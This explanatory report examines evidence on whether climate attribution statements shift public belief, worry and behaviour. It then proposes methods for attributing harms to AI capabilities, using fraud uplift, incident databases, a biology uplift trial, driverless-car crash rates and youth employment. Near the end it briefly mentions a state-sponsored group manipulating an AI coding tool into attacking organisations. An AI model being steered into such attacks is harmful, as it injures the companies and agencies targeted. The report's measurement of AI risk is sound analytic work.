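The 2026 experiment gives the clearest evidence on whether attribution statements affect more than belief, because the same people answered questions about worry and policy and then had a chance to act. They could click a link to World Weather Attribution's website to learn about extreme weather in their own region.

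Converting d into percentage points makes the outcomes easier to compare. When opinion is fairly evenly divided, a shift of d = 0.1 moves about 4% of people across the dividing line. The measured changes in belief roughly follow this rule.

| Outcome | Largest effect (d) | Approximate change | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that climate change made extreme weather more likely | 0.14 | 6 points | Mainly the UK and US |
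| Worry about climate change | 0.06 | 2 points | Mainly the US |
| Support for government action | 0.03 | 1 point | The UK, after heatwave messages only |
| Clicking the link | None detected | None detected | Nowhere |

The effect on worry was less than half the size of the effect on belief, and the effect on support for policy was about a fifth. When planning the study, Thomas-Walters and colleagues set 0.15 as the smallest effect they would consider interesting. With more than 10,000 participants, they could detect much smaller effects, and those on worry and policy support were statistically significant. Both were still negligible by the 0.15 threshold, and even the effect on the main belief question fell just below it when the three countries were combined.

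The researchers argue that their figures may be too low. People who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it minutes later, and the messages used the mild phrase "scientists say" and were written to change belief in the link, not to win support for any policy. Those are fair points, but removing 2,604 people for failing an attention check may have raised the figures. News sites have no such check, and careless readers probably take in less of an attribution statement than the people who stayed in the sample.

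Only 3.2% of participants clicked the link, or roughly 60 people for each text. With so few clicks, the researchers could expect to detect an effect only if a message raised the rate by about half, so the result rules out only a large effect on curiosity. In 2024 the standard wording did make people slightly more willing to say they would discuss the heatwave with others (d = 0.11), but saying so takes no effort.

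The best evidence that attribution can change behaviour comes from an experiment that did not mention the climate. In *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events* (Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting, 2025), 3,031 people played an online game for money. Each player had an anonymous partner and chose between a safe action, which paid $1, and a greedy one, which paid $3 if the partner played safe but nothing to either player if both were greedy. A computer also drew a ball from an urn with 60 green balls and 40 red ones. If the ball was red, both players earned nothing, whatever they had chosen.

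So a greedy player who ended up with nothing could not tell whether the players' greed or the ball was the cause. Only some players learned the cause. Everyone then played again with a new partner and the same odds.

| What greedy players who lost learned | Switched to the safe action | Same loss, cause not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Both players' greed had caused it | 45% | 32% |
| The ball had caused it | 24% | 33% |

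The difference between 45% and 24% is very unlikely to be chance, while the drop from 33% to 24% could be. Knowing the cause didn't help players plan, since they already knew the odds and these had not changed. Switching to the safe action cost them money on average, because at the stated odds it earned $0.60 a round and the greedy action about $1.08. Diekert and colleagues think feelings such as guilt or regret explain the change. When players had the choice, 68% wanted to know the cause, and about half of them bid money to find out.

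This is a real decision with real money, unlike those in the survey experiments, but the players' situation differs greatly from that of people facing a heatwave. Each greedy player had personally caused half of the problem and could stop contributing to it by pressing a different button. Someone who reads that emissions made a flood twice as likely has contributed almost nothing to that flood and can do almost nothing alone to prevent another.

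In the game, telling people that their own side was to blame for a loss made them more careful, but telling them it was bad luck seems to have made them less so. Losses due only to greed and losses due only to the ball were equally common by design, so the two switching rates, 45% and 24%, average about 35%. That is hardly more than the share who switched without any explanation. Attribution scientists have to publish both kinds of result, so the overall effect on behaviour would depend on how often each appears.

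### How long the effect lasts

Participants in the survey experiments answered within minutes of reading, and nobody asked them again a week later, so the results don't show whether they had formed a new belief or were just remembering what they had read. Someone who has just read that scientists blame climate change for the heat may simply be repeating that when asked whether climate change made the heat more likely. The spread of belief from heatwaves to floods and the small rise in worry suggest that a little more than repetition was involved.

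*The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change* found that Americans exposed to a wildfire became more supportive of climate efforts, but that the effect was gone a year later. It would be surprising if the effect of reading a one-sentence attribution statement lasted longer.

Repetition might make up for this, since people who follow the news see attribution statements every summer. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. The heatwave messages had the smallest effect on people who already heard about extreme weather often, which could mean that earlier coverage had permanently changed their minds, or that each further statement adds less. Outside an experiment, most people never see an attribution statement. If one person in ten reads one and reacts as the participants did, a 6-point rise among readers would be a 0.6-point rise nationally, too small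 for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

Participants in an experiment also read only one account of an event, whereas people hear competing explanations of real disasters. Djourelova, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Experience, Narratives, and Climate Change Beliefs*, found that the same disasters raised concern about climate change among American liberals and lowered it among conservatives, while media with opposing ideologies gave conflicting accounts.

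One American survey came close to the design needed to measure lasting concern. *Two-wave panel survey dataset on who feels affected by Hurricane Florence* (Andrews and Smirnov, 2020) describes a survey of 2,244 people in May 2018 about Hurricane Harvey, which had struck the year before. One group read only about the damage, another also read that climate change was making such hurricanes more severe, and a third read that its role was unclear. Everyone then said how worried they were about global warming. In September, days after Hurricane Florence, the researchers randomly assigned the same people to read similar texts about the new storm. The final sample of 1,500 completed both rounds. But the second round asked whether Florence had affected them personally, not whether they were still worried. The survey could have shown whether the text read in May still affected worry in September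 if it had repeated the worry question before showing anyone a new text.

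## Whether people who link a disaster to climate change become more concerned

Outside experiments, people whose homes have flooded form their own view of the cause, often before any attribution study appears. Psychologists use the term "subjective attribution" for a person's belief that climate change contributed to an event, whether or not the science supports it. People who hold this belief tend to be more concerned about climate change than others who went through the same weather, but it is much harder to show that the belief made them more concerned.

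### Experience without attribution

Researchers have mostly asked the simpler question of whether living through extreme weather changes people's views on climate change. In *How will climate change shape climate opinion?*, Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019) reviewed 73 papers and found mixed results. The papers measured weather and opinion in so many ways that they were hard to compare. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank that interviewed Howe, describes the effects he found as limited and inconsistent, and mostly on basic awareness.

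Many people may never connect a disaster to climate change. In Inside Climate News' *Many People Aren’t Connecting the Dots Between Climate Change and Extreme Weather*, Anthony Leiserowitz says that most people do not link a flood or a wildfire to climate change on their own. Polls seem to contradict him. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Views on How to Address the Impacts of Extreme Weather* (2025) reports that most Americans who had experienced extreme weather in the past year saw a link. But asking people about a link already suggests one to them.

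Ogunbode, Demski and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution matters*, studied the role of linking a disaster to climate change after severe UK floods in the winter of 2013–14. People who had experienced the floods saw climate change as a greater threat than other people did, but only if they blamed the floods on climate change. That makes sense, because someone who blames a flood on blocked drains has no new reason to worry about emissions.

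Ogunbode and colleagues also found that people's politics and earlier beliefs about climate change predicted whether they blamed it for the flood, so many of those who made the link may have been worried already. This weakens the support that the result gives to rapid attribution. Even if experience raises concern only among people who make the link, a study that helps more people make it may not raise concern further.

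### A survey in 68 countries

The largest study of the question is *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025). It combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with a computer model of where extreme weather had struck. The model divides each country into squares about 4.5 km wide. A country's exposure to a hazard is the share of its population living in squares that the hazard has affected at least once in recent decades.

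This is a rough measure. It ignores how severe the weather was and how often it returned, and the satellite wildfire data do not distinguish wildfires from fires set on purpose. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not tell whether a participant had lived through a disaster, and an American who lives far from any forest gets the same wildfire score as one whose town burned down.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much climate change had increased the impact of six kinds of extreme weather in their country. The average was 3.80, and every country's average was above the midpoint. They also rated their support for five policies from 1 to 3, with an overall average of 2.37. Protecting forests was very popular, but taxing meat and dairy was not. The survey therefore measured support for policy, which is related to concern but not the same thing.

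The supplement to *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* gives the coefficients. Each is the difference in policy support, in points on the three-point scale, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in exposure or attribution, after adjusting for age, income, politics and other characteristics.

| Hazard | Exposure of the country | Subjective attribution |
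|---|---|---|
| Heatwaves | 0.009 | 0.152 |
| River floods | 0.013 | 0.150 |
| Tropical cyclones | 0.011 | 0.148 |
| European winter storms | −0.011 | 0.148 |
| Droughts | 0.014 | 0.146 |
| Heavy rain | −0.020 | 0.144 |
| Wildfires | 0.027 | 0.139 |

A coefficient of 0.15 is about a third of the standard deviation of policy support (0.43), which is a strong relationship by the standards of opinion research. Only two of the exposure coefficients, for heavy rain and wildfires, were statistically significant, and neither remained significant when the researchers controlled for each country's size and its general level of belief in climate change.

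The exposure estimates are less precise because the analysis compares only 65 countries. Even so, none of the seven ranges extends above about 0.05, the upper end for wildfires. The comparison could show little about heatwaves and heavy rain because almost everyone in every country had experienced them.

Attribution was highest in South America, especially in Brazil and Colombia, and lowest in northern Europe and Africa. It was more strongly related to policy support than average in North America, Australia and several European countries, and less strongly in Peru and South Africa. Cologna and her co-authors suggest a ceiling effect in parts of Latin America. Party politics may also matter, because where parties disagree sharply about the climate, a person's party can shape both their attribution and their policy support.

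The results across countries matched the British pattern poorly. In countries with more river flooding, people who made the link were no more supportive of climate policy than people who made it in countries with less. Greater wildfire exposure was associated with more support among people one standard deviation below the average for attribution (a coefficient of about 0.05), but not among those one standard deviation above it. Heatwaves and tropical cyclones matched the British pattern better, with exposure mattering slightly more among people who made the link. All of these differences are small, and national exposure is a poor substitute for asking people whether their street flooded. The results still count against the idea that a disaster can affect opinion only through attribution.

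### Which came first

People may link a disaster to climate change because they were already concerned about it, rather than become concerned because they made the link. Suppose a flood hits a town of 1,000 people, half of whom were already worried about climate change, and nobody's level of worry changes. Afterwards, 80% of the worried people and 20% of the others blame climate change for the flood.

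| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame climate change | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Do not blame it | 100 | 400 | 20% |

A survey taken after the flood would find a gap of 60 percentage points between people who linked it to climate change and people who did not, even though making the link had no effect on anyone. Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that their results could have arisen this way and call for studies that follow the same people over time.

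Two features of their survey make this more likely. First, they did not ask participants whether they believed in climate change. Someone who thinks the climate is not changing has to answer that climate change has not worsened any floods, and will probably oppose carbon taxes too, which alone would produce a correlation. Second, participants' answers about the six kinds of weather were very consistent with each other (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, which implies an average correlation of about 0.66). People who blamed climate change for droughts mostly blamed it for storms as well. Participants seem to have been expressing one general attitude to climate change more than six separate judgements about the weather.

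The British result is harder to explain by reverse causation, because it compares flooded and unflooded people within each group. But flooding can also change who is in each group. Perhaps residents who were already worried came to blame climate change after being flooded, while unworried residents blamed something else. Flooded people who blamed climate change would then be more worried than unflooded people who blamed it, even if the flood had not made anyone more worried.

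Laboratory behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. In *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, people who more strongly attributed extreme weather to climate change gave more attention to information about carbon emissions relative to information about money. Their exposure to extreme weather made no significant difference. The gap between the parties was also wider among people with high attribution, though one would expect it to be narrower if attribution brought the parties together.

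There is some evidence that experience matters as well as politics. Zanocco, Mote and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing public and scientific extreme event attribution to climate change*, surveyed 1,071 Americans in September 2021. Republicans who reported more harm from extreme weather were more likely than other Republicans to link it to climate change, for every type of event except heat. But the harm was self-reported, and someone who believes that storms are getting worse may be quicker to report suffering from one. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they say their location data were too coarse to settle the question.

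### Asking the same people before and after

The most direct test so far covers three American storms: Hurricane Henri in 2021, Hurricane Ian in 2022 and a band of very moist air that brought heavy rain to Southern California in 2024. *Subjective attribution, experiences, behaviors, and climate policy support during increasingly risky storms* (2026) followed 3,513 people. On average, participants were no more likely to blame climate change after experiencing a storm than before. Those who did blame it were more inclined to take climate action, and for some kinds of action this link was stronger among people who had a bad experience.

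The correlation appeared again, but the storms did not increase the belief on average. The researchers conclude that people quickly decide what caused an event. If so, an analysis published a week or two later reaches many people who have already made up their minds. The unchanged average is also evidence against a large effect of news coverage, since participants could follow the news about the storms. But the average could hide a split between liberals and conservatives like those that followed other American disasters.

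*Experiencing a Severe Weather Event Increases Concern About Climate Change*, a smaller study, reported a different result. Researchers questioned about 120 people before and after Hurricane Irma in 2017. Afterwards, participants were more certain that global warming had caused the hurricane (d = 0.23), and thinking about climate change gave them stronger negative emotions (d = 0.30). They were also more willing to pay higher taxes to protect the environment, but no more willing to accept a lower standard of living. The study is a reason to keep the question open, although the sample was small and the researchers compared many outcomes, several of which were close to the threshold for significance.

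Germany had a much worse disaster in July 2021, when floods devastated the Ahr valley and parts of North Rhine-Westphalia. The University of Hamburg describes a 2025 study by Hoenow and others that found no more support for climate policy in the affected districts than elsewhere. Support was also no different after the floods than before, in the affected districts or in the rest of the country. It was already very high, so this may be another ceiling effect.

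The American panel study that found a short-lived effect of wildfires, Visconti and Young's *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, also examined floods, hurricanes and severe storms. It used surveys of the same people in 2010, 2012 and 2014 to compare how opinions changed in counties with and without a federally declared disaster. Only fires had a detectable effect, of 0.08 points on a five-point scale, and the margin of error reached almost to zero.

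These surveys ended at about the time World Weather Attribution (WWA) began work, so they show how Americans responded to disasters when almost nobody was publishing rapid studies. The floods and hurricanes of those years might have had more effect if rapid studies had accompanied them, but the later storm study does not suggest that much has changed.

### Does the public follow the science?

If published results shaped what people believe, the public should be most confident about the hazards that scientists can attribute best. Zanocco and colleagues checked this by asking people how confident they were that climate change was linked to more frequent and severe events of five types. They then compared the answers with the ratings in the National Academies' 2016 assessment. (Philip Mote, a member of the committee behind it, is a co-author.)

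| Event type | Scientific confidence in 2016 | Answers that count as a match | People who matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme heat | High | Extremely or very confident | 44% |
| Heavy rain and flooding | Medium | Moderately or slightly confident | 35% |
| Hurricanes | Medium | Moderately or slightly confident | 33% |
| Wildfires | Low | Slightly or not at all confident | 31% |
| Tornadoes | Low | Slightly or not at all confident | 48% |

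The typical respondent matched the scientists on two types out of five. Someone who answered at random would do as well on average, because two of the five possible answers for each type counted as a match.

Democrats matched less often than other people overall, although they did better on heat. The scoring method explains much of this. A person who answers "very confident" every time matches only on heat, while a person who answers "slightly confident" every time matches on the other four types without knowing anything about the science. Democrats were more confident about every type of event, so they gained points on heat and lost them on the other four. The result does show that many Democrats are more confident about tornadoes than scientists are, but it doesn't show that Republicans know more about attribution.

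The average answers are more encouraging. Leaving out wildfires, the public ranked the hazards in the same order as the scientists, with heat at the top and tornadoes at the bottom. But people could guess that global warming has more to do with heat than with tornadoes without reading an attribution study. The differences were also small, with the averages for heat and tornadoes only 0.32 points apart on a five-point scale, about a fifth of the spread between individuals.

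The public ranked wildfires first, although scientists had ranked them near the bottom. The survey was done during a record fire season in the American West, and pictures of burning forests are hard to forget. In Cologna's survey of 68 countries, however, wildfires were the events people were least likely to link to climate change. Local fires and news coverage explain this difference better than published attribution results, which are the same everywhere.

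The public may also have been ahead of the formal science on wildfires. Zanocco and his co-authors cite an estimate that warming doubled the area burned in the western United States between 1984 and 2015. The committee's low rating reflected poor models and short records as much as any doubt about the link, and the committee's 2026 successor moved wildfires to the middle of the scale. Only about a third of the 2021 answers would match that new rating, because nearly half the respondents were very or extremely confident.

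People's beliefs about particular hazards therefore seem to depend mainly on their general view of climate change, and less on recent fires or floods nearby. Attribution studies may have contributed to that general view over the years, through reporters and weather presenters, but surveys like these cannot show how much.

### The missing study

No study has yet isolated how a published rapid analysis changes opinion among people affected by the disaster. They experience the disaster, the news coverage and the analysis within a few weeks, so a survey taken before and after measures the combined effect of all three. Comparing them with people elsewhere doesn't solve the problem, because both groups can read the analysis in the national news and the comparison therefore removes its effect.

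A survey conducted before and after Hurricane Helene, which killed more than 250 people in the United States in September 2024, came close to isolating the effect of an attribution statement. According to the science news service idw, University of Gothenburg researchers questioned 1,155 Americans a month before the hurricane and again immediately after it. World Weather Attribution (WWA) issued an attribution statement for Helene and soon had to analyse another storm, as its *Yet another hurricane wetter, windier and more destructive because of climate change* describes. But two rounds of questions cannot separate the effect of the statement from that of the storm. Researchers would need to question people before the storm, between the storm and the statement, and after the statement. The presidential election five weeks after Helene also gave people other reasons to change their minds about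 climate policy.

WWA's timetable leaves up to two weeks for the extra survey round. The small size of the effect is a bigger obstacle. If only one affected resident in ten reads the analysis, belief would probably rise by 0.6 percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting that rise, researchers would have to question about 110,000 people before the release and another 110,000 after it.

In a cheaper design, researchers would send the real analysis to a random half of a group of affected residents on the day it appears, then question everyone a month later. About 1,100 people in each half would be enough to detect a 6-point change in belief, but detecting the 2-point change in worry that the largest experiment found would take nearly 10,000 in each half. Researchers would also have to find out how many people come across such an analysis on their own.

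## How an incident could be attributed to an AI capability

Someone must attribute an incident to artificial intelligence before anyone can test whether such attribution makes people more worried about AI. The calculation could follow the one for heatwaves. P1 would be the probability of the incident in the actual world. P0 would be its probability in a counterfactual world where people lack a particular AI capability but keep all their other tools.

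No published study appears to have attributed a single incident to an AI capability, and nobody appears to have proposed a general method for doing so. The nearest work borrows ideas from epidemiology. Climate scientists did the same after Allen suggested it, according to *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017), but AI researchers have mostly used these ideas to track whole classes of harm over time. Research on "responsible AI" has not produced such a study or method either. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that this research has made much more progress on preventing harms than on deciding afterwards who is responsible.

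### A fraud with and without a model

Suppose a type of fraud attempt succeeds 6% of the time when the fraudster uses a language model and 2% of the time with other tools. PR is then 3 and FAR is 0.67. Out of 1,000 attempts with the model, 60 succeed instead of 20, so the model accounts for 40 of the 60. These figures and the two variations in the table are invented.

| Assumption | Attempts with and without the model | Success rate with and without | Frauds with and without | PR | FAR |
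|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model only improves each attempt | 1,000 and 1,000 | 6% and 2% | 60 and 20 | 3 | 0.67 |
| It also triples the number of attempts | 3,000 and 1,000 | 6% and 2% | 180 and 20 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Fraudsters could use a rival model instead | 1,000 and 1,000 | 6% and 5% | 60 and 50 | 1.2 | 0.17 |

Suppose the model triples the number of attempts from 1,000 to 3,000. Fraudsters would have made 1,000 of these anyway. Those produce 60 frauds, 40 of which would not have succeeded without the model. The other 2,000 attempts happen only because of the model, so all 120 of the resulting frauds depend on it. An investigator who could tell which kind of attempt had reached a victim could therefore replace the average of 0.89 with either 0.67 or 1. These figures assume that the model never causes an attempt to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. Some of the new attempts may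 also replace other crimes, in which case total harm rises by less than these ratios suggest.

The rival model makes it harder to blame one company. If several similar models are available, removing any one of them would prevent few frauds, although removing them all would prevent two thirds. Chevron could similarly argue that removing only its oil would make little difference because other companies also sell oil.

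An analyst has to say exactly what the counterfactual removes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed judging models that anyone can download by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what people can already do with existing tools. It found that many earlier studies had not measured this. In its two examples, the marginal risk was low for one kind of misuse and considerable for the other.

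*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the fraud calculation. It divides the risk of a cyberattack into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage done. It estimates each factor with and without AI to find the uplift, which is how much more attackers can achieve with AI than with their other tools. AI can raise the success rate, increase the number of attacks or let attackers take on larger victims. No single factor explained most of the uplift across the nine types of attack modelled in the paper.

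These are forecasts for types of attack, based on expert judgement. The researchers also asked language models to play the part of experts. For one type of attack, cybersecurity experts estimated a much larger increase in risk than the models did, in places by more than a factor of ten. Murray and his co-authors advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### What incident databases can and cannot count

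The best-known record of past AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project that has collected reports of harm and near misses since 2020. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These totals are provisional because the database keeps adding incidents for past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

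*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why a rise in reported AI incidents is hard to interpret. The count depends on how likely each use of AI is to cause harm, how much people use AI, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Reported incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If people used AI twice as much and reporting stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22%. If journalists also became twice as likely to report an incident, harm per use fell by about 61%.

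The database relies on news reports, so the news values that Galtung and Ruge described affect which incidents it includes. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) uses more than 200 of these incidents to identify six ways in which AI causes harm, from deliberate misuse to tools that work as intended but are used in the wrong setting. An incident counts as AI harm only if there is a direct link between what the system did and the damage. Such a link shows that AI was involved, but not what would have happened without it. Hoffmann notes that the database probably contains too many attention-grabbing cases. It also leaves out harms that rarely occur as separate incidents, such as harm to education from relying too much on AI.

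One entry can represent a single victim or thousands. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases in 2024. For 2025 they found 12 entries, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost all the increase came from two entries, one based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

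Here too, people can demand a finding before the evidence supports one. Abraham and colleagues describe a blog post in which the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days after the post, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately. They estimate that harmful chatbot conversations in the United States rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled from 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, the share of conversations that were harmful fell. Both estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's figures. The share of bad responses comes from conversations that OpenAI described as "challenging", so applying it to all conversations about suicidal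 thoughts or self-harm probably exaggerates the harm.

This method compares one year with the year before, when chatbots were already common, so it cannot show whether the people in those conversations would have been better off without a chatbot. That would depend on whether they would have talked to a doctor, a friend or nobody instead. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a full analysis would subtract any harm AI prevents.

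Even good official data on fraud leave a lot out. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, up from about 48,000 the year before. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints, with losses of $632 million, mentioned AI. If the invented FAR of 0.67 applied to them, AI would account for about 2,900. But many victims would not know that a fraudster had used AI, and most victims of fraud never complain to anyone. Nobody records failed attempts either, so Mengesha and colleagues cannot tell whether deepfake investment scams are rising faster than attempts, and they class them as "unclassifiable".

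### Trials that measure uplift

An experiment can estimate what would have happened without the AI system, which a database doesn't show. Researchers randomly give some people an AI system and others only ordinary tools, then compare how many succeed. With about 375 attempts in each group, they would have a good chance of distinguishing a 6% success rate from a 2% one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial in a physical laboratory of whether language models help beginners with skills that could be misused to make dangerous viruses. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a set of biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models, with some of the usual safety filters switched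 off.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The probability ratio (PR) is 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, the models would account for about 60% of the successes among people who had them, while at the bottom they would have made success much less likely. The difference was not significant, but the results do not rule out a large one.

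The tasks were much harder than experts and experienced forecasters had expected when they predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis of all the tasks pooled together, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which shows how useful the "other tools" in a counterfactual can be.

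The participants with models also started more of the tasks and got further through them. A model may lead people to try something they would otherwise have thought too difficult, and a comparison of success rates alone would not show this. The trial also could not measure how many people outside a laboratory would want to misuse such skills. It provides one factor in the calculation, for one group of people using the models of mid-2025.

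### Driverless cars

Analysts can compare whole populations when someone records both the harm and the exposure, as happens with driverless cars. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and the industry publishes estimates of the distance its cars have driven. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reported incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them involving property damage. Over the same period, the distance driven more than tripled, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so incidents per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. A reporter could truthfully write that crashes had nearly doubled without mentioning that the rate had fallen. The 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated, but the error would have to be very large to reverse the result.

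These figures compare the cars only with their own record a year earlier. To attribute crashes to the technology, an analyst would also need to know how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. In a hypothetical case where human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes and the driverless cars had 200, PR would be 0.2 and FAR would be −4. Human drivers would have had five injury crashes for every one involving a driverless car, or four more. Such a result would give people a reason to worry less, as attribution does for cold spells.

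The ratio depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. The cars look better against an average that includes drunk and tired drivers than against sober, alert drivers alone. The first comparison is useful to a city deciding whether to allow the cars, and the second to an engineer who wants to know how well they drive.

Investigators can also infer very little about any one crash from a PR below 1. For heat, FAR can serve as the probability of necessity because warming hardly ever prevents a hot day. Driverless cars don't meet that condition, because they avoid many crashes that human drivers would have had and may have some that human drivers would have avoided. In the invented example, anywhere from none to all of the 200 crashes might have happened with a human at the wheel. Investigators need the car's own records to find out whether a human driver would have had a particular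 crash.

Most kinds of AI harm have no such records of exposure. Abraham and colleagues used California's mandatory collision reports to check how much anyone could learn from the AI Incident Database alone. The database held only 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles over more than ten years, and the average reporting delay was 170 days, far too long for rapid attribution. They concluded that statistical models could not determine the risk from such data, and suggested that expert panels instead judge whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or established, much as health agencies did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

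### Jobs that nobody was offered

The effect of AI on employment is a hazard spread over millions of workplaces and mixed up with everything else that affects the economy. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied it with payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared the most exposed two fifths with the rest.

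Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

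The less exposed occupations serve as an estimate of employment without AI, but AI may have affected them too. If young people who failed to find work as programmers took jobs in those occupations, employment would have fallen in the more exposed group and risen in the less exposed one. The gap between the two groups would then be larger than the number of jobs lost.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings on the employment gap for young workers as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), lists three findings that support a role for AI: the gap has kept growing since interest rates peaked, it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. It also lists three that weaken the case: the gap shrinks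 when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data do.

They also note that studies with other data and methods have found varied results. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites some that found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That is early for an effect of ChatGPT, which came out in the last weeks of that year.

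Even if AI caused the whole American gap, it would be very hard to attribute one layoff to it. A firm that dismisses a worker after buying an AI system may also have lost a customer or borrowed too much, and we can't observe what the same firm would have done without the software. An employer's own explanation is weak evidence, since investors would rather hear about efficiency than falling sales. Layoffs may also be the wrong thing to examine, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and to a lesser extent from workers leaving or losing their jobs.

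Suppose 1,000 young people apply for jobs in an occupation exposed to AI. Employers would have hired 100 of them without AI, but hire 81 with it. Of the 919 rejected applicants, 19 would otherwise have been hired. The chance that AI made the difference for any one rejected applicant is therefore about 2%, even though employers are hiring 19% fewer people. None of the 919 could win a civil case that required a more than 50% chance that AI was the cause, and a reporter looking for a victim to interview could not identify the 19.

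Heat deaths are just as hard to identify individually, but epidemiologists can estimate the total from decades of daily records. Economists have less than four years of data since ChatGPT appeared, and they measure exposure to AI by judging which tasks a model could do, which is less direct than measuring temperature.

### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Climate scientists have long weather records, and physical models they can run with and without human greenhouse gas emissions. Nobody has a comparable model of how fraudsters, employers or patients would behave without AI. Analysts have to find real people without access to AI, or ask experts to imagine how such people would behave.

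People who have not been exposed to AI are getting harder to find. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI can affect people who never use it. For example, an insurer may use it to decide their claim, or a hospital may use it to decide how long they wait. AI companies' data cover only their own users, and the paper compares relying on those data to studying the effects of smoking only in people who buy cigarettes.

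The cause also changes quickly. Carbon dioxide traps heat in the same way decade after decade, so WWA can reuse a method for years. AI companies update their models every few months, and a chatbot gives each user different answers. During the eight weeks of the biology trial, two of the companies released new models, and participants began using them. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended. By then, developers had also produced more specialised biology tools. A baseline measured this year may be out of date by the time an incident happens next year.

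Unlike storms, people also adapt. If a company blocks a fraudster, they can turn to another model, and potential victims may learn to recognise the trick. P0 therefore depends on how long the counterfactual lasts. In the week after a model disappeared, many of its users might be stuck, but most would have found a substitute after six months.

Much of the information that could settle these questions is private. European law requires companies to report serious incidents involving certain AI systems to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a few developers and the most serious incidents, and they do not require public disclosure either. WWA can download the rainfall data for a flood within days, but an outside analyst may never learn how many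 people used a model on the day of an incident.

Harm from AI can be traced more directly than harm from climate change. An AI company's logs can record what a user asked for, what the model produced and when, whereas nobody can trace the heat in a particular city to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding tool into attacking large companies and government agencies with little human help. Outsiders usually can't trace an incident to a model because, as Hoffmann observes, they generally cannot tell which model is behind a harmful system.

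For some incidents, identifying the system largely identifies the cause. If facial recognition software gives the police the wrong name and they arrest that person, the error plainly contributed to the arrest. Mengesha and colleagues found enough documented cases to show that this happens, but could not estimate how often, because nobody keeps a full count of searches by state and local police. In employment, by contrast, economists can measure a gap across millions of workers but cannot tell which of them AI affected.

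Logs are less conclusive when a person uses AI as one tool among several. They can prove that a fraudster used a model, but the fraudster might have succeeded without it. An analyst would have to read what the model contributed and judge how easily the fraudster could have got it elsewhere. If the model only repeated advice from the first page of search results, P0 is close to P1, even if the fraudster consulted it often.

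## Whether attributed AI incidents change public concern

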